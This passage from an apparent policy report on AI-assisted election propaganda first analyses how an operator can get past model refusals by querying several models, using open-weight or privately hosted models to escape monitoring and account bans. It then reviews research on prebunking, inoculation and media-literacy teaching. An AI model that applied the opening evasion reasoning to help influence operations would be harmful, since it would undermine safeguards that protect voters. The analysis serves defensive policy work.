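None of these benchmarks measures propaganda, and even a ten-month lag may hardly matter for ordinary posts and articles. GPT-3 already came close to matching real covert propaganda, and the leading open-weight models are far more capable. The lag matters more for harder work, such as holding long conversations with voters or managing many accounts.

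Operators can also make up some of the difference by letting a weaker model do more computation for each answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched OpenAI's o3-mini with such a method. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar to make a small Llama model more persuasive. Goemans and colleagues warn that extra computation narrows the lead that closed models' safeguards depend on.

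### The arithmetic of asking several models

An operator doesn't need every model to comply, only one. Suppose the river-treaty firm puts the same request to three models that comply with 9%, 44.5% and 90.7% of requests, as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Ministral 14B did in InfoOpsBench. If their refusals are independent, so that one model's answer tells us nothing about another's, the probability that all three refuse is the product of their refusal rates:

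0.91 × 0.555 × 0.093 ≈ 0.047

At least one model therefore complies about 95% of the time.

In practice, different models tend to refuse the same requests, partly because some requests are more obviously objectionable than others. Several models will refuse to write that a government is breeding deadly viruses, while most will write a mild complaint about a river treaty. Developers also train their models on similar text and to avoid similar harms. An operator therefore gains less from trying a second model than the calculation implies.

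In the extreme case, the stricter models refuse everything that the most permissive one refuses, so the operator succeeds only as often as with the permissive model alone, which is 90.7% of the time. If the models refuse independently, the operator succeeds 95.3% of the time. The true figure for the three models should lie between these limits. The table gives both limits for three sets of models.

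| Models the operator can ask | At least one complies, if refusals are independent | At least one complies, if refusals overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| Only the two stricter ones | 49.5% | 44.5% |
| Five models that each comply with 44.5% | 94.7% | 44.5% |

The overlap between models' refusals matters a great deal when all the available models are fairly strict, but makes little difference when one model complies with nearly everything. With five models like GPT-5.6 Sol, an operator could get almost all posts written if the models refused independently, but fewer than half if they all refused the same requests.

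By the same arithmetic, a strict company can achieve little alone. If Haiku refused every request, the operator's success rate with all three models would fall only from 95.3% to 94.8%. If Ministral 14B did not exist, the rate would fall to 49.5%, but Mistral has published the model's weights, so nobody can withdraw it.

These figures leave out the effort and expense of switching models and any difference in how useful the compliant answers are. The firm may have to open another account or learn to run a model itself, and the model that complies may write worse posts. An operator who starts with the strictest model also shows that model's developer what the campaign is about.

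### Cost and delay

The case for access controls rests partly on these frictions. When the river-treaty firm loses its ChatGPT account, it has to find a new email address, phone number and payment method, and it may lose saved instructions that took weeks to refine. The delay could be decisive if the ban comes a few days before the referendum, but a ban a year earlier would probably be only a nuisance.

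Open-weight models make the switch cheaper. The firm needn't buy a server, as CopyCop's backers did, because commercial hosts rent out access to such models. Epoch AI's data include versions of Kimi and DeepSeek models that run on two of these hosts, Fireworks and Together. Hosts could monitor their customers much as OpenAI does, though this would not reach an operator who runs a model on a private machine. Goemans and colleagues list cloud governance among the measures that could supplement safeguards on the models themselves.

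Incident reports can't be used to measure how often bans succeed, because they record the operators who come back or go elsewhere. A small firm that gives up after losing its account leaves nothing to report. The published cases therefore probably make bans look less effective than they are, though there is no way to tell by how much.

### What hosted models reveal

Monitoring has produced more tangible results. OpenAI learned from the one account behind the Takaichi request about a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, which the user called "cyber special operations". The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics.

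Investigators matched some of these claims to public evidence. One report described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Such material had spread online in August 2023. Another described fake accounts on the social network Bluesky in the names of leading dissidents, and investigators found five for one critic, Hui Bo, all created on the same day. The user also claimed that operators had provoked Hui into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account.

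ChatGPT had apparently produced none of the content that investigators found. The operators had used it mainly for their paperwork, and that paperwork exposed them. Platforms can use this information to look for coordinated complaints or batches of impersonators, whichever model the operators use. If the user had edited the same reports with a model on a private computer, OpenAI would have learned nothing.

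A company therefore has a reason not to ban an operator too quickly. If OpenAI had closed the account on the day of the refusal, it would not have seen the status report or the hashtag that led investigators to the campaign. Waiting did fairly little harm in this case, because the user was getting little more than edited reports. It would have been harder to justify with Bogus Bylines, whose operators were using ChatGPT to polish articles that real outlets then printed.

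Operators don't necessarily leave a service when it refuses a request. After ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user with the plan, the user came back for help with routine work. But other operators learn from published reports what gave their predecessors away, and as open-weight models improve, they have less reason to risk detection on a company's service. No AI company can read CopyCop's instructions to its model. Outsiders know about the model mainly from the machine-generated text left on its websites and from what Dougan has chosen to say in public.

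## Prebunking and inoculation

Prebunking warns the audience in advance, so it can limit the damage from an influence operation even when the operator runs a model on a private server, where account bans have no effect. Trials show that short videos and texts help people recognise the manipulation they were warned about, at least for a while and at very low cost. The evidence that people then share less propaganda is much weaker, and researchers disagree about whether some of the training improves judgement or mostly makes people suspicious.

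### How inoculation is meant to work

Most prebunking research builds on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. The theory is based on an analogy with vaccines, which teach the body to fight a virus by exposing it to a version too weak to cause illness. According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, a persuasive attack too weak to change someone's mind can likewise trigger defences such as critical thinking.

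Suppose the election commission in the river-treaty country wants to inoculate voters against fake experts. It first warns them that somebody may try to fool them before the referendum, which is meant to create a sense of threat that motivates them to defend their opinions. The commission then shows a weakened example, such as a cartoon professor from a made-up institute who claims that the treaty will dry up every bathtub in the country. Finally, it refutes the example by showing that no university has any record of the professor. A voter who later reads an opinion piece from the River Policy Institute should remember the cartoon and look up the author.

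The medical comparison overstates the protection if taken literally. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) caution in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* that psychological inoculation generally protects less well than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

### Claims and techniques, videos and games

A claim-specific prebunk refutes one expected falsehood, such as a claim that a treaty gives a neighbouring country control of a dam. A technique-based prebunk teaches people to recognise a method, such as inventing an expert or blaming a minority for a complicated problem. Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which claim-specific inoculation had larger effects, probably because a specific fact is easier to remember and apply. But claim-specific prebunking requires someone to predict the claim, whereas techniques recur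 across many claims, so a government can teach people to recognise them months before it knows which claims an operation will spread.

Inoculation can be passive, as when people watch a video or read a text, or active, as when they play a game. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player is a fake news producer who has to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques that include impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, tested *Bad News* on 2,188 people and found that it increased resistance to false stories that had gone viral. But the participants had come to the game's website on their own, and most voters will never choose to spend 15 minutes on such a game, whereas a video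 can be shown as an advertisement to people who weren't looking for it.

### Short videos in the laboratory and on YouTube

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known video trials. The researchers made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They used humorous, nonpolitical examples so that viewers wouldn't reject them for partisan reasons. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral.

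The study reports effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At *d* = 0.5, the average viewer does better than about 69% of the people who saw the unrelated video. In the first five experiments, the videos had the largest effect on recognizing the technique (0.28 to 0.68), the task closest to the lesson. The effect was smaller on telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and smallest on the quality of decisions about what to share (0.10 to 0.22), which matters most for the spread of propaganda.

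Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, which about 967,000 people watched. Within 24 hours, the researchers asked some of the viewers a single question, which was to pick the technique a headline used from four options. They asked the same question of a demographically similar group that had not seen the videos. Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than the comparison group by *h* = 0.09, a measure of the difference between two proportions. If about half of people answer correctly, that is a gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points. The effect was just below *h* = 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that mattered.

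### A larger effect on Instagram

A newer field study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), reports a far bigger gain. The researchers showed British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about fearmongering, with a fake headline linking yoga to cancer. In a later poll, 59.6% of those who had seen the video correctly identified the manipulation in another headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group, a gap of 21 points. A second poll five months later found a gap of 22 points.

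There are reasons to doubt that the video caused all of this. The poll had one question with two options, and the control group did worse than random guessing would. Instagram's advertising system didn't allow proper random assignment, and only people who had watched at least half of the video could join the treatment group. To collect 403 answers from each group, the researchers had to target 45,285 treated users but 188,137 controls. The treated users were about four times as likely to answer, which suggests that they were more engaged to begin with. That could also partly explain why they clicked on a link to learn more about three times as often (0.31% compared with 0.11%). The researchers could not tell whether any of the same people answered the five-month poll.

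The YouTube figure is a safer guide to an advertisement's effect. The largest campaign so far, which Google and its partners ran before the European elections of June 2024, had a smaller effect still. It reached more than 120 million YouTube users with prebunking videos. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 1.53% in Google's surveys on the platform.

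### Facts about elections in the United States and Brazil

The strongest evidence for claim-specific prebunking comes from *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025). The study tested messages against claims of widespread election fraud, which Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro had promoted openly. The results are also relevant to covert operations, which often push similar claims. More than 5,500 people in the United States and Brazil took part, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025). The prebunk warned participants that others might try to mislead them, then explained how officials keep elections secure.

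In the American experiment before the 2022 midterms, 75.4% of those who read the prebunk accepted that Joe Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 71.8% of the control group. Among Republicans the figures were 38.5% and 32.5%. In Brazil, the share confident in the 2022 election rose from 56.6% to 63.4%, and among Bolsonaro's warmest supporters from 20.0% to 28.2%. The messages often worked best on the people who were most misinformed beforehand, partly because many others had no room to improve.

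A third experiment, again in the United States, tested whether the warning was necessary. Some participants got the facts with the warning, others got the facts alone, and a control group got neither.

| Share who believed false statements about elections | Control | Facts with warning | Facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Republicans | 41.3% | 24.4% | 19.7% |

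Both versions corrected false beliefs, but the warning made the message less effective among Republicans. Carey and colleagues suggest that it may have reminded Republicans of fact-checkers, whom many of them regard as biased. The facts alone also improved five of six measures of trust in elections, while the version with the warning improved none significantly. The two versions differed reliably on only one of the six measures, so this doesn't prove that warnings do harm. The results are still a problem for inoculation theory, in which a sense of threat is essential, because new information seems to have produced the benefits here.

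The effects on trust were also modest. In the third experiment, 86.8% of the control group were confident in the 2022 election, the same share as among those who had read the facts alone.

### How long the effect lasts

An operation can start months before a vote, so how long a prebunk lasts matters as much as how well it works at first. Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people, testing some immediately, some after about ten days and some after about a month. Some participants also got a reminder, or booster, about nine days after the first session. The table gives the effect compared with a control group, as Cohen's *d*.

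| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the scientific consensus about climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not reported for this experiment | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in eight days and more than 60% in a month. The video's effect was much smaller at first, but 78% of it remained in the experiment shown here. However, Maertens and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that the effects of games and videos lost significance within two weeks unless people got a booster. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the effect of the same emotional-language video faded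 within 48 hours. Including the Instagram result, estimates of how long the effects of very similar videos last range from two days to five months.

Memory of the lesson predicted how long it protected people, and motivation mattered less. The video booster in the table repeated how to spot emotional language. Another booster that only reminded people of the threat did little better than no booster (0.26 compared with 0.23). This fits the American finding that adding the warning to the facts brought no further benefit. A defender with money for a second round of advertising should probably spend it on repeating the lesson shortly before the vote rather than on warning people again about deception.

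### Discernment and suspicion

People can catch more false posts either by getting better at telling false from true, which is called discernment, or by calling more posts false in general, which also means rejecting more true ones. Researchers can't tell which has happened if they ask participants only about false posts.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates them. It treats each post as having some apparent degree of falseness. False posts seem more false on average, but the two groups overlap. A reader sets a threshold and calls everything above it false. Discernment depends on how far apart the two groups are, and bias depends on where the reader puts the threshold. If *H* is the share of false posts that the reader calls false and *F* is the share of true posts that the reader wrongly calls false, a common measure of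 discernment is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. (This d′ is a different quantity from Cohen's *d*.)

Take a voter who judges 100 false posts and 100 true ones, and two imaginary training courses.

| | False posts called false | True posts called false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 1.1 |
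| After course A | 74 | 33 | 1.1 |
| After course B | 74 | 20 | 1.5 |

Both courses raise the number of false posts caught from 60 to 74. Course B improves discernment, while course A only lowers the threshold for judging a post false. The difference grows when most posts are true, as in an ordinary feed. If 20 posts in 1,000 are false, course A leads the voter to reject about three more false posts and about 127 more true ones, which would suit an operator who wants people to distrust everything.

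In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argue that the inoculation games resemble course A. They reanalysed data from five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They measured discernment by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates true items above false ones. Their bias index runs from −1 to 1 and rises as people become more inclined to call items false. The table shows four of the samples.

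| Game and year of the study | Players | Discernment before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

Bias rose clearly in all four, while discernment barely moved, though the largest sample showed a small real gain. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham limit their conclusion to tests that used comparable true and false items, and the 2019 study instead compared headlines the researchers had invented with real news. In another *Go Viral!* experiment, discernment improved among players, but it also improved among people who hadn't played.

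The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall.

This reply uses more data, but it may not settle the matter. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If their false items share an unrealistic giveaway, participants could learn to spot it in every experiment, and adding more such experiments would not fix the problem. Stafford also notes that an independent 2024 study with its own data again found more scepticism without better discernment. Stafford nevertheless moved back towards thinking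 that inoculation works, which seems a fair reading.

The European video trial adds evidence on both sides. Biddlestone and colleagues surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over in 12 countries, three months after the 2024 elections. Participants watched a video about scapegoating, missing context or personal attacks, or a control video of Lionel Messi's career highlights. They then rated how manipulative posts were and picked the technique each used. For neutral posts, the right answer was "none of the above".

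On the ratings, the 50-second videos improved discernment slightly (*d* = 0.08 to 0.12) and did not make neutral posts look more manipulative. On the multiple-choice task, viewers more often identified the technique correctly in manipulative posts, but they also more often saw a technique in neutral posts, which had none.

The study's headline figure for this task, an improvement in "technique discernment" of up to 0.38, is misleading. Biddlestone and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the share of correct answers on neutral posts from the share on manipulative posts, so a viewer who starts seeing manipulation in neutral posts gets a higher score. Comparing the gain on manipulative posts with the loss on neutral ones is more informative. For the long scapegoating video, the gain was 0.36 and the loss 0.20, which probably leaves some real improvement. For the 20-second version, the gain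 was 0.21 and the loss 0.19. Gains and losses were also nearly equal for the other two short videos, so on this task the shortest format looks a lot like course A. This is a problem because short videos are the easiest to run as advertisements.

### Sharing and other behaviour

Recognising a technique when a survey asks about it is easier than noticing it unprompted while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested the harder task in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They had 3,832 people scroll through a simulated feed and watch either the emotional-language video or a control video partway through. The researchers recorded what participants liked and shared and how long they spent on each post.

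The video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed was limited to invented posts that used emotional manipulation and neutral versions of them (*d* = 0.16). The effect on sharing disappeared when the researchers added invented posts that used other techniques. With real tweets, the video made no meaningful difference. The real tweets are a slightly unfair test, since an emotional tweet may be honest and a well-trained reader has no reason to avoid it. The result from the mixed feed of invented posts is stronger evidence against videos, because that feed contained the kind of post that the video describes.

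Another simulation, reported by McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, was more encouraging. Inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts among 2,430 people in the UK using a mock platform. But a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, is closer to the pessimistic view. It found that inoculation made false content less credible and true content more credible, but had no reliable effect on people's intention to share false content. Ancina, Zumbrägel and Krämer (2026), in *I Don’t Believe Misinformation, But I Might Share It*, found the same pattern in a small experiment on messaging apps. In the European trial, the videos improved sharing decisions on balance, but mainly by making people more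 willing to share neutral posts.

Of these studies, only Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) looked at real posting, on X when it was still called Twitter. They targeted users who followed accounts that had spread misinformation with an inoculation video, targeted a matched group with a control video, and tracked what both groups posted. Neither of their two campaigns meaningfully changed what users posted. In the first, about 0.47% of the links posted by each group led to unreliable sites.

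This is weak evidence about whether the video worked, because the platform's privacy rules meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted users may have seen it, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. If the video had cut the sharing of unreliable links by a tenth among those who saw it, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75% of its value, from 0.470% to about 0.466%, which is too little to distinguish from noise. Roozenbeek and colleagues also showed that noise could produce statistically significant effects in either direction, depending on how many hours before and after the campaign they compared.

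### What a campaign could achieve across an electorate

The benefit to a whole country depends on three quantities:

gain across the electorate = effect per viewer × share of voters who watch × share of the effect left on voting day

The table applies this to a referendum with 10 million voters. The effects per viewer come from the European campaign, the 2022 YouTube test and the Instagram study, with the European 1.53% treated as percentage points. The 78% is the share of the video effect that remained after 29 days in the experiment by Maertens and colleagues, and the 100% reflects the stable Instagram result. The other figures are assumptions.

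| Scenario | Effect per viewer | Voters who watch | Effect left | Gain across the electorate | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.53 points | 30% | 50% | 0.23 points | 23,000 |
| Middle | 4.5 points | 30% | 78% | 1.05 points | 105,000 |
| High | 21.4 points | 60% | 100% | 12.8 points | 1,284,000 |

The highest result is more than 50 times the lowest, mostly because the trials found very different effects per viewer. The middle scenario is the most believable, and it is cheap. The Instagram advertisement cost $8.25 per thousand showings. At that price, showing it to three million voters would cost about $25,000, or 24 cents for each additional person who can name the technique. The real cost would be higher because many people skip an advertisement before learning anything from it. In the European survey, only about 3% of participants remembered seeing the campaign's video, although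 many of those surveyed lived in countries where it didn't run.

The campaign enables 105,000 more people to answer a quiz question correctly, but most of them will never encounter the operation. If 5,000 voters read the River Policy Institute's opinion piece, about 53 would recognise the fake expert because of the video in the middle scenario. Showing the video to every reader of that newspaper would raise the number to about 175. Prebunking is therefore poorly suited to countering one small operation. It makes more sense as general protection against a technique that many campaigns, foreign and domestic, are likely to use, or against a claim that is about to reach millions.

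### What carries over to AI-made propaganda

Technique-based prebunking should remain useful for AI-written content to a greater degree than most advice about spotting fakes, because a manipulation technique such as a false dichotomy is the same whether a person or a model writes it. The general point of the 2022 video study is that people can learn to recognize such patterns without anyone knowing the content in advance, which ought to apply to content that hasn't been generated yet.

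Readers used to be able to spot some foreign propaganda by its clumsy grammar. Operators still make such mistakes, as the awkward hashtag in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi shows, but a chatbot can remove them in seconds, so advice to look for them is no longer reliable. Teaching this advice could even do harm, because readers may conclude that a fluent article is genuine.

The more successful AI-assisted operations also relied on different techniques from the ones researchers have tested most. The videos usually cover emotional language, but Bogus Bylines got sober articles about foreign policy into real outlets, and Dark Clark's front published research by people who believed in it. A reader trained to notice outrage would have found little to object to in either. These operations lied about who was behind the work, so a more useful lesson would cover invented experts, borrowed reputations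 and how to check an author. *Bad News* teaches impersonation and *Go Viral!* teaches fake experts, but the advertising campaigns described above covered neither.

Inoculating people against persuasion in conversation is harder still. The trials tested people on short posts, headlines and statements, which can't respond to objections. Inoculation is supposed to help people produce counterarguments, but a chatbot can reply to a counterargument, concede a point and try something else. A voter who spots a false dichotomy may get a better argument in the next message. Claim-specific prebunks have a different problem, because the most persuasive chatbots in the large British experiment filled their conversations with factual claims, far more than an election commission could refute in advance.

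A general warning about persuasive chatbots is unlikely to be enough. Participants in the 2025 voter experiments had such a warning, and many still moved towards the AI's candidate. They had no training in what to look for, so inoculation that includes such training might work better.

### Using AI to write prebunks

Claim-specific prebunks seem stronger, but somebody has to write each one before the claim spreads. AI could speed up the writing a lot. A monitoring system like the one behind InfoOpsBench could alert an election commission to a new rumour about the river treaty, and a model could draft a short factual reply in every language voters speak. The model could also write the follow-up reminders that text-based prebunks need.

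The American and Brazilian results suggest that such a text could be quite plain. If new facts account for most of the effect, the model doesn't have to invent a clever weakened example or a dramatic warning, but it does have to get the facts right. Chatbots in the British persuasion experiment made many false claims, and the operator could accurately criticize an official message that got even one polling date wrong. Someone who knows the election rules would have to check every draft, which limits how fast the commission can respond.

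Prebunking also requires choosing which rumours to answer. Most covert posts get only a handful of views, so a prebunk could introduce a false claim to far more people than the operation would. Models with strict safeguards may also refuse to help with some prebunks, because even a weakened example of propaganda can resemble the real thing.

Making text easier to produce doesn't get people to read it, a problem the commission shares with propagandists. The commission has some advantages over them because it can use its own name, buy advertisements openly and print the facts on the polling card that every voter receives.

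## Media literacy teaching

Media literacy teaching gives people habits for judging any news, including claims nobody predicted, whereas a prebunk prepares them for a particular claim or trick. The best evidence comes from a school course in India. Four months later, its pupils were still better at telling true news from false. Short lists of tips cost very little, but their effects mostly fade within weeks, and they can make people doubt true news as well. Training can also help people spot AI-made images, though there is little reason to expect the gains to last as image generators improve.

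### Tips, lateral reading and courses

NSTC's *Information resilience* (2026), a review by an Australian government science council, separates long-term education from training in verification and from tips placed in people's feeds. A tip is meant to change a reader's first reaction. One of Facebook's tips is to be sceptical of shocking headlines, which requires no research. Lateral reading, a verification technique, is meant to change what the reader does next. The reader leaves the page and looks up who is behind it, as professional fact-checkers do, instead of studying the page for signs of quality. A long course can teach both, and can also change what pupils think it is acceptable to believe and pass on.

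If a cousin sent a voter the River Policy Institute's opinion piece, the tip about shocking headlines wouldn't help, because the piece is sober. A search for the institute would find its own website and little else, which ought to make the voter wary. A voter who had taken a course might also hold off forwarding the article and tell the cousin why.

Published trials of media literacy teaching report large benefits on average. Huang, Jia and Yu (2024), in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, combined 49 experiments with a total of 81,155 participants. Teaching reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations, improved discernment by 0.76 and reduced the sharing of misinformation by 1.04. Several sessions worked better than one.

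These averages are probably too high. An effect of 1.04 would mean that the average person who received the teaching shared less misinformation than about 85% of those who didn't, but sharing was the hardest thing to change in the prebunking trials. The large trials described below also found much smaller gains in discernment than 0.76. Missing studies may partly explain this. APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from American psychologists, warns that researchers may not have published literacy studies that found no significant effect.

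### What short lessons achieve

In April 2017, Facebook put its "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested the tips in surveys around elections in the United States and India. In the United States, the share of people who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Belief in mainstream headlines fell about a quarter as much on the study's four-point scale, so the gap in belief between mainstream and false headlines widened by 26.5%.

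About three weeks later, only a third of that improvement remained. The tips also had no measurable effect on whether people later visited false news sites, although the researchers could check this for only some participants.

The tips had less effect in India. Among highly educated Indians surveyed online, the gap widened by 17.5%, and the improvement was no longer detectable in the second survey. Many of them may not have absorbed the tips, since only 28% answered all the questions about them correctly, compared with 66% of the Americans. The tips had no detectable effect among people interviewed face to face in a largely rural area of northern India.

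In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2021) tested an hour of in-person teaching in a field experiment with 1,224 people during India's 2019 election. The session covered inoculation, corrections and the importance of verifying claims, but it did not significantly improve people's ability to identify misinformation. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying stories that suited their views.

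Trials like these are hard to compare because each uses its own headlines, participants and measures. *Combating misinformation*, a megastudy by Fazio and colleagues, addressed this by testing nine prominent interventions in an identical setting with 33,233 participants in the United States. Many of the interventions improved discernment, both in judging the accuracy of health and political headlines and in deciding what to share.

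A defender can therefore give more weight to a measure's cost and how many people it will reach, rather than having to find the one technique that works. The megastudy included misleading headlines as well as plainly false ones, so it is more relevant to operations such as DCWeekly, which slanted ordinary news reports. But like most of the prebunking trials, it tested people on headlines that researchers showed them.

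### Looking up the source

Lateral reading takes more effort than following a tip, but it addresses deception about who is speaking, which defines an influence operation. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to look up news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims.

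Both trained groups improved slightly, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Both also seemed to search for more information, a habit the training was meant to create. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, and the trained groups no longer had a detectable lead.

Looking up outlets mainly reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims increased trust in trustworthy ones. A defender who worries about making people suspicious of all sources might therefore prefer to teach them to search for claims, or to teach both methods.

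Operators can prepare for readers who check sources. A search would have exposed No Bell's invented expert but not Dark Clark's front organization, which employed real researchers. A network with hundreds of websites, like CopyCop, can also make a fabricated story appear to have several independent sources. AI makes it cheaper to fill those websites, so readers need to check whether sources are independent as well as count them.

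### A school course in Bihar

*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a much longer programme in Bihar, India's poorest state. Several countries had already introduced media literacy courses in schools, but nobody had rigorously measured what a sustained course achieves. The researchers worked with a state government agency and recruited 13,592 pupils, aged 13 to 18, in 583 villages. They randomly chose about half the villages for the course. Pupils in the other villages got lessons in conversational English, so that both groups spent a similar amount of time in class.

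The course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. It began with what misinformation is and the damage it can do, then covered psychological and media biases. In the third session, pupils learned how to judge sources and verify claims, for instance with a reverse image search. The last session was about vaccines and how to talk to relatives. One pupil played a parent who repeats a false claim at dinner, and another practised responding. All the examples were about health, because the partnership with the government ruled out politics.

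The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with the pupils who learned English.

| Outcome | Soon after the course | About four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils telling true health news from false | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Pupils telling true political news from false | Not tested | 0.31 |
| Pupils deciding which health news to share | 0.21 | Not reported |
| Pupils judging which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
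| Parents telling true health news from false | Not tested | 0.27 |

The result for political stories is the most impressive because these went viral during India's 2024 general election, after the course had ended, so pupils could not have been remembering answers from class. Six of the eight health stories in the first test were also new to them. The pupils were no better than the control group at defining ideas such as confirmation bias, but they could apply what they had learned. Party loyalty made no consistent difference, unlike in Badrinathan's earlier trial.

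Parents who had never attended a class improved about as much as their children, but Amar and colleagues could detect this improvement in parents reliably only for health news. Parents may have picked up facts about health from the handouts and homework that pupils brought home, without learning the more general skill.

The effect on pupils' ability to judge sources halved within four months, which is less encouraging for defence against influence operations. The test also included questions about doctors, rumours and WhatsApp messages, and doesn't show whether the pupils could recognise a fake think tank.

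The contrast with the one-hour session suggests that repetition matters, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the Bihar pupils were also younger and their course avoided politics. The trial also can't separate the effects of the material, the classmates and the teachers. The researchers recruited teachers for the two courses separately, so better teaching could account for some of the gain. The results rely on what pupils said in surveys. The researchers did not track what pupils shared in everyday life, and only 11.5% of the pupils owned a mobile phone.

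Amar and colleagues estimate that the course cost $4.84 per pupil, and that it would cost less than $1 if existing public school teachers taught it and the one-off expense of writing the curriculum were excluded. Nobody has tested this cheaper version. The trial's 50 teachers were chosen from 400 applicants and included journalists and fact-checkers, while Bihar's public school teachers are often overworked or absent.

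### What Finland can show

Finland has long included media literacy in its school curriculum. If Finns prove hard to mislead, the lessons may not be the reason. Finland also has good schools, high trust in public institutions and a language that few foreigners write well, any of which could protect Finns even if the lessons did nothing. Comparing Finland with its own past wouldn't isolate the effect of the lessons, because social media and propaganda have changed over the same years. The language barrier is also weaker now that chatbots can write fluent Finnish, so past resistance may not predict future resistance.

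Finland's experience shows that a country can keep teaching media literacy in ordinary schools for years. The Bihar trial could not show this because it used specially recruited teachers, but it did compare similar groups that differed mainly in what they were taught, a comparison Finland can't provide.

Places that are now introducing lessons could provide both kinds of evidence. New Jersey was the first American state to require media literacy teaching from kindergarten onwards. If schools or states start at different times, researchers can compare pupils who have had the lessons with similar pupils who haven't yet. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Badrinathan is planning a further study in Brazilian public schools to compare two ways of teaching the subject.

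The same article raises two obstacles to wider use. Politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach pupils to recognise it, and school courses don't reach adults, who make up the whole electorate in most countries. The spread to parents in Bihar helps a little with the second problem. Money is another constraint. *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (Stainfield and Weaver, 2024) reports that UNESCO ran 26 programmes in 59 countries or regions in 2022 and 2023 with just under $5 million, or about $85,000 for each place.

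### Doubting true news

Teaching people to doubt false news can lead them to doubt true news too. In 2022, researchers tested media literacy tips, fact-checks and news reports about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page and then rated true and false statements. In the United States, most interventions reduced belief in false statements, but most also reduced belief in true ones. In Poland, most increased doubt about true statements, and only the fact-checks clearly reduced belief in false ones. The interventions had no significant effects in Hong Kong.

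The standard tips on spotting misinformation slightly reduced belief in false statements in the United States and did not significantly increase doubt about true ones in either the United States or Poland. The researchers also wrote tips on recognising biased news, hoping to make people less suspicious of accurate reports. These tips instead increased doubt about true statements by 0.10 points in the United States and 0.16 in Poland on a four-point scale, without clearly reducing belief in false ones. A week later, all the effects in the United States had disappeared.

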